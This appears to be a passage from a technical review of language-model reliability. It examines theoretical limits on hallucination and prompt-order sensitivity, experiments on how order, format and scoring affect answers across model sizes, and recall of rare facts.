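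Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simulated data. They checked whether the average generated outcome drifted and whether the relation between outcomes changed with the distance between them, and compared the results with 95% intervals from a standard Bayesian model. On yes/no data with 50 observations and 25 generated outcomes, most results fell inside the intervals, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 generated outcomes, more results fell outside. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on short texts about symptoms and disease.

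A small defect could explain the failures on longer runs. If a model departs from the correct procedure with probability p at each step, the chance of at least one departure in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. At p = 1%, that is 22% for 25 steps and 63% for 100.

On the yes/no data, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as the reason, so this ranking doesn't isolate the effect of size. The models date from 2023 or earlier. The experiment never reordered a prompt, so it produced no flip rates.

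### How far answers can spread across orderings

Chlon and colleagues put a limit on the effect of order for yes/no questions that come with n passages of evidence. Let q_π be the probability of "yes" when the passages are in order π, and let q̄ be the average of q_π over all orders. The dispersion is the average distance between q_π and q̄. The main assumption is that each passage's position has a separate, additive effect:

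log(q_π / (1 − q_π)) = a + Σ w_i ψ(r_i)

The constant a doesn't depend on the order, w_i is the weight of passage i, and r_i is its position. The weights are not negative and add up to 1. The function ψ gives the effect of a position, and moving from position r to r + 1 can change it by at most C/r, where C is a constant. Under these assumptions,

dispersion ≤ (C/4)(H_n − 3/2) + a term that vanishes as n grows.

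H_n is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to log n + 0.577. (The published formula omits the 0.577, but this doesn't affect how the limit grows.)

The proof compares two random orderings. A probability changes at most a quarter as fast as its log-odds, which gives the factor 1/4. Moving a passage by m positions changes ψ by at most C(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), and averaging this over two random positions gives approximately C(H_n − 3/2). With C = 0.2, the limit is about 0.08 for 10 passages and 0.19 for 100. Dispersion can never exceed 0.5, so the limit for 60 passages is useless if C is above roughly 0.6, where the limit is higher than that.

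The limit grows logarithmically because the effect of position is assumed to fall off as C/r. If the effect fell off faster, the limit would stop growing, and if it fell off more slowly, the limit would grow as a power of n. The assumption also makes late positions nearly interchangeable, since moving from position 59 to 60 can change ψ by at most C/59. A model that strongly favors the last passage it reads would violate the assumption unless C were large. The additive form excludes cases where one passage changes the meaning of another.

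Model size doesn't appear in the formula. It could matter only through C, and the theory doesn't predict whether C falls as models grow.

Chlon and colleagues checked the logarithmic trend on Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 3,059 yes/no items with 3 to 60 passages each. They presented each item's passages in 16 orders and fitted the line a + b log n to the average dispersion at each number of passages, n. The slope b was 0.377 for Qwen, where the line explained 74% of the variance, and 0.147 for Llama, where it explained 52%.

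This is weak support for the theorem, which concerns fully random orders. The experiment divided the passages into six consecutive bands and shuffled only within each band, so no passage could move when there were six or fewer, while a passage could move up to nine places when there were 60. The design itself therefore caused some of the growth in dispersion. The size of the Qwen slope is also hard to interpret. With natural logarithms, it implies that dispersion rises by 0.377 × log 20, or 1.13, between 3 and 60 passages, more than twice the maximum possible value. Dispersion may well grow with the number of passages, but these figures don't establish how fast.

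### A ceiling on what a prompt can determine

A model may also fail because its prompt doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, measures how far a prompt X determines the correct output Y. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone reads the prompt, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference is the mutual information I(X;Y). Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as

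R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y).

The proof that no model can exceed this ceiling uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. A model turns the prompt into an internal representation T, and T into an output Ŷ. The output can therefore have no more information about Y than the prompt had:

I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Dividing by H(Y) gives the ceiling, which holds for any architecture and any number of parameters.

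Majumdar splits the missing information into C_r, which someone could supply, and C_u, which has no settled value because it depends on taste or judgment:

1 − R* = I(C_r;Y|X)/H(Y) + I(C_u;Y|X,C_r)/H(Y) = δ_r + δ_u.

The split works exactly only if the prompt, C_r and C_u together determine Y.

For example, suppose a user asks a model to predict where they will eat tonight, and their town has eight equally likely restaurants. The prompt mentions Italian food, which leaves four. Opening hours, which a search could find, rule out two more. The user will choose between the last two on a whim.

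| Information available | Restaurants left | Uncertainty | Ceiling | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 bits | 0 | 12.5% |
| Prompt | 4 | 2 bits | 1/3 | 25% |
| Prompt and opening hours | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 | 50% |

Both δ_r and δ_u are 1/3. Retrieving the opening hours raises the ceiling from 1/3 to 2/3, but adding parameters can't raise it in either case. Majumdar proves that added context can raise the ceiling by at most δ_r. The bound doesn't establish how well a particular model uses that context.

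A model's accuracy can exceed R*. If 99% of transactions are legitimate and the prompt contains no information about which ones, then R* = 0, but a model that always answers "legitimate" is right 99% of the time. A low R* also doesn't force a model to make false statements. In the restaurant example, a model could truthfully reply that two Italian restaurants are open and that it can't tell which one the user will choose, even though this reply doesn't predict Y.

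The ceiling also doesn't limit how many facts a larger model can learn. The question "What is the capital of France?" has one fixed answer, so R* = 1. Majumdar treats missing world knowledge as part of the uncertainty in factual questions. Under that treatment, the inequality no longer applies to a model that learned the fact in training, because the model has information about Y that didn't come from the prompt.

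A related result gives a minimum probability of failure. If F is the probability of an acceptable output, then

1 − F ≥ (H(Y) − log 2M) / (L log V) − R*,

where M is the largest number of reference answers that a single output can match, L is the output length in tokens and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If the eight restaurants were the entire vocabulary, the minimum failure rate given the prompt would be (3 − 1)/3 − 1/3, or 33%. The true minimum is 75%. With a realistic vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, log V is 17 bits and the right-hand side is negative, so the formula sets no limit. Majumdar acknowledges that it is trivial for tasks whose answers are nearly determined, and many factual questions are of that kind.

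Majumdar assumes that each token in a long output has a probability of at least ε of introducing an unacceptable error, and that later tokens never repair it. The probability that an output of L tokens succeeds is then at most e^(−εL), or 37% for 1,000 tokens at ε = 0.001. A larger model may have a smaller ε, and the bound may not hold for a model that corrects its own mistakes.

Majumdar also derives a scaling law:

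loss = max(A/N^α, B/D^β) + H(Y|X).

The Chinchilla formula adds the two shrinking terms, but here only the larger one matters, so extra parameters would stop helping once the training-data term was the larger. The floor H(Y|X) corresponds to Chinchilla's E, and neither is an error rate.

The derivation assumes that patterns of dependence between tokens weaken as a power law, with the k-th strongest proportional to k^(−ν). It implies α/β = ν/(d(ν + 1)), where d reflects the architecture. Majumdar finds the corrected Chinchilla ratio of 0.95 consistent with d near 1 and a moderately large ν. But if d is exactly 1, ν must be about 19, which would make the second-strongest pattern about 500,000 times weaker than the strongest. This is a weak test, because two adjustable numbers can easily match one ratio. A better test would be to train models with far more parameters than their data can support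 and check whether the loss stops falling.

Majumdar also compares top scores on public benchmarks. Scores on most writing tests have leveled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics scores that have leveled off are close to perfect. Scores on Natural Questions, a question-answering test, have also leveled off well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but errors in the reference answers could produce the same plateau.

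### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

Kalai and colleagues address false statements directly. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E. They define err as the probability that a base model, meaning one that has not yet had post-training, generates an error. They then consider a classification task in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. A simple rule turns the base model into a classifier: label a statement valid if the model's probability of generating it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_iiv is the share of statements this rule misclassifies, then

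err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof covers both kinds of misclassification: accepting an error and rejecting a valid statement. Every error that the rule accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts 10% of E, the model generates errors at least 10% of the time. Rejecting valid statements also implies generated errors, because a calibrated model must put about as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid statements below the threshold have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so together they hold at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest falls on errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake concerns only half of the classification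 task.

Suppose the statements are birthdays, with one correct date and 364 wrong ones for each person, and every person is equally common. A model always gives the correct date for 70% of people and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 30%. The rule rejects every date for that 30%, including the correct ones, so it misclassifies 30% of the valid half and err_iiv = 0.15. Calibration is perfect, so δ = 0. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 0.30 − 1/364, or 29.7%, and the actual rate is 29.9%.

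Kalai and colleagues show why δ should be small after initial training. If the model's probabilities above the threshold were too high or too low in total, rescaling them would reduce the loss. At a local minimum, no such reduction is possible, provided the model can represent the rescaled probabilities.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a more concrete limit comes from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen once in a sample approximates the probability that the next item will be completely new. If 20% of training examples are singletons, about 20% of new questions will concern people absent from the data, and a calibrated model that answers them has to guess. The singletons themselves aren't the source of the errors, since a model could memorize them.

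With 99% probability, the theorem gives

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 log n)/√n − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, n is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with sr = 20%, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the minimum is 18.0%. With only 1 million examples it would be 7.7%, because the correction for chance is larger. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the limit can't be much higher.

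This result holds for any training algorithm and does not depend on the number of parameters. A larger base model trained on the same data cannot learn birthdays that the data omit, and it will keep guessing them if it stays calibrated. More data can lower the singleton rate. Whether F(N) levels off for such facts therefore depends on whether the training data grow with the model.

Other errors arise because the model can't represent the right pattern, and a better model does help with these. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. Such a model can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because it uses only the words "out of". It makes the same prediction when the sentence begins with "He", so its error rate on this pair is at least 50%. A model that uses the whole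 sentence can avoid the error. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word in its reasoning, counts letters reliably. At least part of this gain comes from reasoning while answering, not from size, although the two models also had different post-training.

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable for all language models. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions those tools cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the system's miscalibration, δ, would be large. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated in this sense. In a calibration plot for GPT-4, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely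 before reinforcement learning and less closely afterward. The theorem therefore doesn't set a minimum error rate for a released chatbot.

The drawback of abstaining is that the database system would leave most questions unanswered. Common tests also discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and errors and abstentions both earn zero, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

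*Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that counts any statement the training distribution can't produce as a hallucination, even if it is true. A lower limit on hallucination in that framework is therefore a limit on unsupported statements, some of which may be correct.

### Errors that never reach zero can still be rare

Other papers claim to prove that every possible language model must hallucinate. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses Cantor's diagonalization method. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, present a version of the argument as a limit on scaling. They list all the models in a class as h_0, h_1, h_2, ... and all possible inputs as s_0, s_1, s_2, ..., then define the correct answer to each input s_i as something other than the output of model h_i. Every model on the list, however large, is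 therefore wrong on at least one input.

The construction defines the true answers so that they contradict the models' outputs. It proves that no model is correct under every conceivable set of facts, but the facts people ask about were not chosen this way. Mohsin and colleagues also argue that each model must fail on infinitely many inputs, but their published proof guarantees only one error per model, because it selects the model for input k with the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k. Using a list that repeats every model infinitely often repairs the proof.

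Another argument uses the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of corrections would produce such an algorithm, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many. This argument assumes the model always answers yes or no. A model that may answer "I don't know" can avoid every false statement, though it will leave infinitely many programs undecided.

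Another of their arguments is about capacity. A model with 405 billion parameters of 16 bits each stores about 6.5 trillion bits. It can't store a random yes/no answer for every string of 43 bits, because there are about 8.8 trillion such strings. Adding parameters raises this limit. The argument shows that a finite model can't hold an unlimited number of unrelated facts, but it doesn't show that the facts people need exceed the capacity of current models. Retrieval also lets a system keep facts outside the model.

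Suzuki and colleagues answer the diagonal proofs by pointing out that infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 0 with probability 1/2, question 1 with probability 1/4, question 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 20 onward makes infinitely many errors, but users see one only about once in a million questions.

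They then prove that a training method exists that can bring the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are. The training examples must have correct answers and come from the same distribution as users' questions. The method memorizes short inputs and their answers, and with enough data it has seen nearly every short input that users will send. Covering inputs of up to 20 characters from a 27-character alphabet requires more than 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better if it has to work for every possible truth. Real language has regularities that would reduce the requirement.

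This doesn't conflict with the limit that Kalai and colleagues derived from singletons, because their limit applies to a given amount of data. As a sample from a fixed distribution grows without end, its singleton rate falls to zero, and the minimum error rate falls with it.

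## Experiments on input order across model sizes

The proofs don't establish whether larger models depend less on order in practice. To test this, researchers give models of several sizes the same worked examples, answer options or documents in different orders. Other studies vary only a prompt's format, such as its punctuation and capitalization. People often cite format studies as evidence about order too, but model size has not affected all of these sensitivities in the same way.

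### The order of worked examples

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, showed how much the order of these examples could matter. In one task, SST-2, the prompt contains four labeled reviews, such as "the greatest musicians" with the label "positive", and the model labels a new one. Some of the 24 possible orders gave an accuracy above 85%, while others gave about 50%, the same as guessing.

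The experiments covered six models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 series and 11 text classification tasks. The table gives mean accuracy and its standard deviation across prompts for SST-2 and for Subj, another two-label task. The last column gives the average standard deviation across all 11 tasks.

| Parameters | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 deviation | Subj accuracy | Subj deviation | Average deviation, 11 tasks |
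|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 58.9% | 7.8 | 52.1% | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 billion | 61.0% | 13.2 | 54.4% | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| 0.8 billion | 74.5% | 10.3 | 56.4% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.8% | 10.8 | 59.7% | 10.4 | 7.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 78.0% | 10.7 | 49.1% | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 175 billion | 93.9% | 0.6 | 71.2% | 7.3 | 2.4 |

The average deviation rises with model size at first and then falls. The smallest model looks stable on Subj only because its accuracy is already close to chance, so a bad order can't lower it much. At 175 billion parameters, the effect of order nearly disappears on SST-2 but remains large on Subj.

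The largest model's figures are less certain because, to save money, Lu and colleagues tested it on only 2 sets of examples in 12 orders each, compared with 5 sets in 24 orders each for the other models. The deviations may include differences between the sets of examples as well as between orders. Lu and colleagues also tested no model between 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the results don't show where the improvement began.

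A good order for one model was often a bad order for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on one with 0.8 billion. The rankings of the 24 orders for the models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters had a correlation of only 0.05, so a developer couldn't have found a good order on a small model and reused it on a large one. With most of the bad prompts, the model gave nearly every input the same label.

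Example order no longer always matters. In 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues found that it made no difference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

### The order of answer options

Guan and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini on five tasks, including multiple-choice questions and choosing the better of two answers. They measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall, before and after shuffling the input. On MMLU, GPT-4o scored 0.83 both times, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.76 to 0.73. But on judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, GPT-4o fell from 0.74 to 0.72 when the sentences swapped places, while GPT-4o mini stayed at 0.67. Across all five tasks, each tested with and without worked examples in the prompt, the larger model lost less in 7 of 10 comparisons.

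This is weak evidence about size, since OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count. The noise floor was also not measured, and F1 can hide flips just as accuracy can. Scores fell in 16 of the 20 tests and rose in only 2, whereas shuffling should help about as often as it hurts if the original order is arbitrary. Guan and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen some of the test data during training, in which case part of the loss would come from removing a familiar order.

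More recently, *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open decision models with 1.7 billion to 27 billion parameters and two closed ones. Decision models read a question with its options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. The researchers asked each question with K options in K orders, so that every option appeared once in every position. They then compared each model's average accuracy with the share of questions it answered correctly in all K orders.

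On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy by this stricter measure. Larger models tended to lose less, but the difference was sometimes small. Mammoth (27 billion parameters) lost only about 3 points less than d3-nano (2.2 billion). The two models come from different developers, so differences in training could have hidden a larger effect of size or caused the 3-point gap.

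The losses grew with the number of options. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy on a task with 4 options and 44.2% when the same task had 151. Some of that decline comes from the measure, because a model had to answer correctly in more orders when there were more options. A model that answers every question correctly in 99% of orders would be right in all of 4 random orders on 96% of questions, but in all of 151 on only 22%.

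Small effects also compound when a system makes several decisions in a row. On web-navigation tasks, Mammoth kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. If it lost the same share independently at every step, it would keep 0.888⁵, or about 55%, by the fifth, so the later steps need not be more sensitive than the first.

Flip rates are hard to compare across studies that try different numbers of orders. In *Maya a1* (2026), a study of another decision model, two random orders exposed 77% of the unstable questions with 3 options but only 48% of those with 12. Four orders exposed 82% of the unstable 12-option questions.

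### The position of a document

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested how a document's position in a long prompt affects how well models use it. For each of 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, they gave the models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position in the list.

Accuracy was usually highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst-case accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

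The size comparison used Llama-2 models with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smallest did best when the passage was near the end and gained nothing from having it at the start. The two larger models had the U-shaped curve, doing better when the passage was at the start or end than when it was in the middle. Added size therefore improved the models' use of the beginning of a long prompt but did not remove the position bias.

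Training and architecture mattered too. Instruction tuning cut MPT-30B's gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. Flan-UL2, whose encoder lets each passage attend to later ones, had a gap of only 1.9 points on prompts no longer than those it was trained on, but the gap grew on longer prompts. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and later re-tests have found much smaller position effects on some tasks.

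### Five kinds of order in one audit

Paruchuri and colleagues' audit of 18 models, Facet-Probe, compares five kinds of order. They took items from 12 datasets and tested each in six orders, rearranging answer options, passages of evidence, ranked documents, sets of images, or mixtures of text and images.

None of the 18 models was free of flips. The average flip rate across models was 24% for images, 26% for ranked documents, 36% for options, 41% for evidence and 50% for mixtures. Gemini-Pro 3.1 was the steadiest model, with an average of 13.4% across the five kinds. Two families of open models allow a comparison of sizes:

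| Model | Options | Evidence | Ranked documents | Images | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-VL, 0.8 billion | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-VL, 2 billion | 67% | 57% | 41% | 58% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-VL, 4 billion | 46% | 47% | 23% | 33% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-VL, 9 billion | 40% | 41% | 28% | 20% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-VL, 27 billion | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | 45% | 50% | 28% | 23% | 65% |
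| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 44% | 46% | 19% | 33% | 57% |
| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 40% | 42% | 19% | 26% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion | 29% | 42% | 37% | 25% | 60% |

For answer options, the flip rate falls with each increase in model size in both families, which is the clearest evidence that scale reduces order-sensitivity in the strict sense. Flips caused by reordering evidence also fall or stay level. But for ranked documents, the Qwen models stop improving at 4 billion parameters, and the largest InternVL model flips almost twice as often as the two next-largest. The image results are hard to interpret because one of the two image datasets had only 18 usable items left after the researchers removed questions that refer to images by position.

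All four InternVL models ran with 4-bit compression, so compression can't explain the differences in results between them, as it might for the Qwen models, where only the largest used it.

Some of the flips are noise. Paruchuri and colleagues also sent two Gemini models the same order six times at temperature zero. On a set of medical images, Gemini-Pro's answers flipped on 10% of items when the order changed and 3% when it didn't. On medical questions with retrieved evidence, they flipped on 20% and 11%. Order therefore accounts for 70% of its flips in one test and 45% in the other, and the 13.4% average overstates the effect of order. The open models had no matching control at temperature zero, though they used greedy decoding on a single local graphics processor, which should keep their noise low.

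Across all 18 models, flip rates fell as ability rose, with a rank correlation of about −0.95. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers estimated ability from the same answers that produced the flip rates, and models from one family aren't independent cases.

### Prompt format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the worked examples and their order fixed and changed only details such as separators, spacing and capitals. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled 10 equivalent formats and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst. The median difference was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters.

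Large spreads between formats persisted at all three Llama-2 sizes, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points for every size, with either one or five worked examples. The format could also change which size scored higher. If one of the two larger Llama-2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points in another format.

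The strongest evidence that scale helps is a 2026 study of 50 open models. Instead of counting changed answers, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how combinations of words contribute to an answer. They mask some words of a question and its options and record the model's score for the correct answer, expressed as log-odds. They repeat this for every subset of words. The interaction of a set of words S is

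I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′),

where the sum covers every subset S′ of S, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S′) is the score when only the words in S′ are visible.

For example, suppose a sentence contains the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner. The model's score is 0 when both words are masked, 0.2 when only "green" is visible, 0.3 when only "hand" is visible and 1.5 when both are. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.0, which is what the words contribute together beyond their separate effects. All the interactions add up exactly to the model's score, although most are close to zero.

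Qin and colleagues then change the prompt template and compare each sizable interaction before (a) and after (b):

change = |a − b| / ((|a| + |b|)/2).

The result is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it vanishes or changes sign. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" moved from 0.624 to 0.608, giving a result of 0.03. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" moved from 0.518 to −0.059, giving a result of 2. The model's sensitivity score is the average result over all interactions, questions and pairs of templates.

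Four factors went with a lower score:

- Instruction-tuned models were steadier than base models.
- Larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models were steadier than mixture-of-experts models, even with similar numbers of active parameters.
- Prompts with worked examples gave steadier results than prompts without them.

Only the last of these is an inference choice. Most models got the largest benefit from the first example.

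All four factors mainly improved the stability of interactions between few words. Interactions involving more than two-thirds of the input words were the least stable to begin with and barely improved, even in larger models. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, still had an overall score of 1.27, equivalent to every interaction growing or shrinking by a factor of about 4.5. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the measure is relative. An interaction that shrinks from 0.12 to 0.01 counts as a change of 1.69, although it hardly affects the answer. In the examples that Qin and colleagues examined, most sizable interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

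The main experiments used five templates that differed in details such as capitalization and separators, so they don't measure order-sensitivity. One additional check, on open-ended tasks, used paraphrases and reordered instructions and led to the same conclusions. The researchers report these two changes together, so the effect of order alone is unknown.

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found a less consistent effect of size in models that answer questions about images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* describes how they combined four kinds of option label, four delimiters and three separators into 48 formats, and rotated the options to cancel out the effect of their order. They compared sizes on only one dataset, V*Bench. The variation in accuracy across formats fell from 7.1 points in the Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters to 2.6 in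 the one with 32 billion. (The highest and lowest scores listed for the smaller model are 9.1 points apart, which would make the improvement larger.) In Gemma-3 models, the variation rose from 3.9 points with 4 billion parameters to 5.9 with 27 billion.

The Gemma result may partly repeat the pattern in the early GPT models. The smaller Gemma model averaged only 34%, so its accuracy couldn't fall as far with a bad format. The study covers two model families and one dataset, so it can show that size doesn't always reduce sensitivity to format, but not how often it does.

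Rosenthal and colleagues attribute some of the variation to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. It may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which the model should give as its answer, never appears in the prompt. Several models did worse in formats where this happened. Models of different sizes in one family usually share a tokenizer, so adding parameters does not remove this cause.

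### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity arises because scoring methods can mark the same answer differently under different prompts. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each and scored the answers in two ways. One used a fixed rule, such as comparing the probabilities of the options or matching the output to an expected string, and the other used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether an answer meant the same as the correct one.

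On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the fixed rule. The standard deviation was 28 points with the fixed rule and 0.5 points with the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which isn't possible with so small a deviation, though 1.7 would fit.) On MATH, where the fixed rule recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, sensitivity to the template was low with both methods.

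The paper's own human check shows that the objection has limits. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the share was 48%. Average accuracy barely moved because the changes largely canceled out. These figures exclude changes from one wrong answer to another.

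Hua and colleagues varied templates rather than option order, and their objection applies more strongly to format than to order. A new template can change how a model writes its answer, so a fixed scoring rule may fail to recognize the answer. Reordering the options doesn't change the labels, instructions or expected form of the answer, so a poor scoring rule should make about as many mistakes in each order.

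The format results are therefore the most vulnerable to scoring effects. Sclar and colleagues scored answers mainly by comparing the probabilities of the valid options. They found even larger spreads when they matched the beginning of the written output, but that is also a fixed scoring rule. Their maximum spread of 76 points may reflect the scoring more than what the model knew. Qin and colleagues rely on the probability of one correct answer token, which can fall if a template makes the model more likely to begin its reply in another way. Instruction tuning and worked examples both teach a model what form of answer to give, so some of their stabilizing effect could come from this. Rosenthal and colleagues report that failures to follow instructions don't explain their results, although the tokenization problem they found comes from the multiple-choice format, not the models' grasp of the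 images.

For answer options, the finding that flips become rarer with model size but don't disappear still stands, because scoring errors are less likely. Decision models output option probabilities, so there is no written answer to misread. Facet-Probe asks for a single label and maps it back to the option it stood for, which leaves little room for error.

Facet-Probe's figures for evidence and ranked documents are less reliable. Facet-Probe compared short written answers after only simple normalization, so a change from "NYC" to "New York City" could count as a flip. This might contribute to the largest InternVL model's high flip rate on ranked documents. For mixtures of text and images, a judge model decided whether each answer was correct, which lowered the apparent flip rates by 10 to 90 points compared with raw text. The 50% average already includes that correction.

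The older order studies are also fairly safe from formatting and scoring artifacts. Lu and colleagues kept the layout and label words the same in every order. Liu, Lin and colleagues accepted any output that contained a correct answer, wherever the relevant passage appeared in the input. In a separate test, they asked models to look up a value in a long list of random codes. When the relevant entry was near the start, LongChat-13B tended to write a program to find the value instead of giving it. More lenient scoring wouldn't have made those responses correct, because they didn't contain the value.

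The table lists what each study found about size. Its last column mixes different measures, so the rows aren't a ranking.

| Study | What changed | Parameters | Effect of greater size | Sensitivity that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Order of worked examples | 0.1 to 175 billion | Rose, then fell | Average deviation of 2.4 points at 175 billion, but 7.3 on Subj |
| Guan and colleagues | Order of options, sentences and passages | Not public | Usually a smaller loss | Up to 4 points of F1 for GPT-4o |
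| Liu, Go and colleagues | Order of options | 1.7 to 27 billion, and two closed models | Tended to fall, sometimes only slightly | At least 13.5% of average accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | Position of the relevant document | 7 to 70 billion | Bias toward the end became bias toward both ends | U-shaped curve at 70 billion |
| Paruchuri and colleagues | Five kinds of order | 0.8 to 38 billion, and six closed models | Fell steadily for options, unevenly for documents and images | 13.4% of items for the best model, including noise |
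| Sclar and colleagues | Format | 7 to 70 billion, and GPT-3.5 | Did not remove the spread | Median spread of 7.5 points across models |
| Qin and colleagues | Mainly format | Up to 72 billion | Fell within each series | Score of 1.27 out of 2 for the most stable model |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Format, with option order controlled | 4 to 32 billion in the open models | Fell in Qwen2.5-VL, rose in Gemma-3 | 2.6 and 5.9 points in the larger models |

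## Experiments on ungrounded output across model sizes

Larger models make fewer false statements on most tests. The improvement is large for facts that appear often in training text and for requests that a well-known principle rules out, but much smaller for rare facts and for invented names that look real. Several recent papers argue that larger models have also become less reliable in some respect, but much of their evidence is a share or ratio that rises with size while the number of errors falls.

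### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest such documents, so questions about rare facts weren't simply harder.

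To test for cause and effect, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few because the first model had already done badly on them.

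In the BLOOM family, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extrapolating this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that competitive accuracy on rare facts would take about a quadrillion parameters, some 5,700 times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. Also in 2022, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues) introduced PopQA, a set of questions generated from the public database Wikidata and ranked by the popularity of their subjects. Models reliably recalled facts only about popular subjects.

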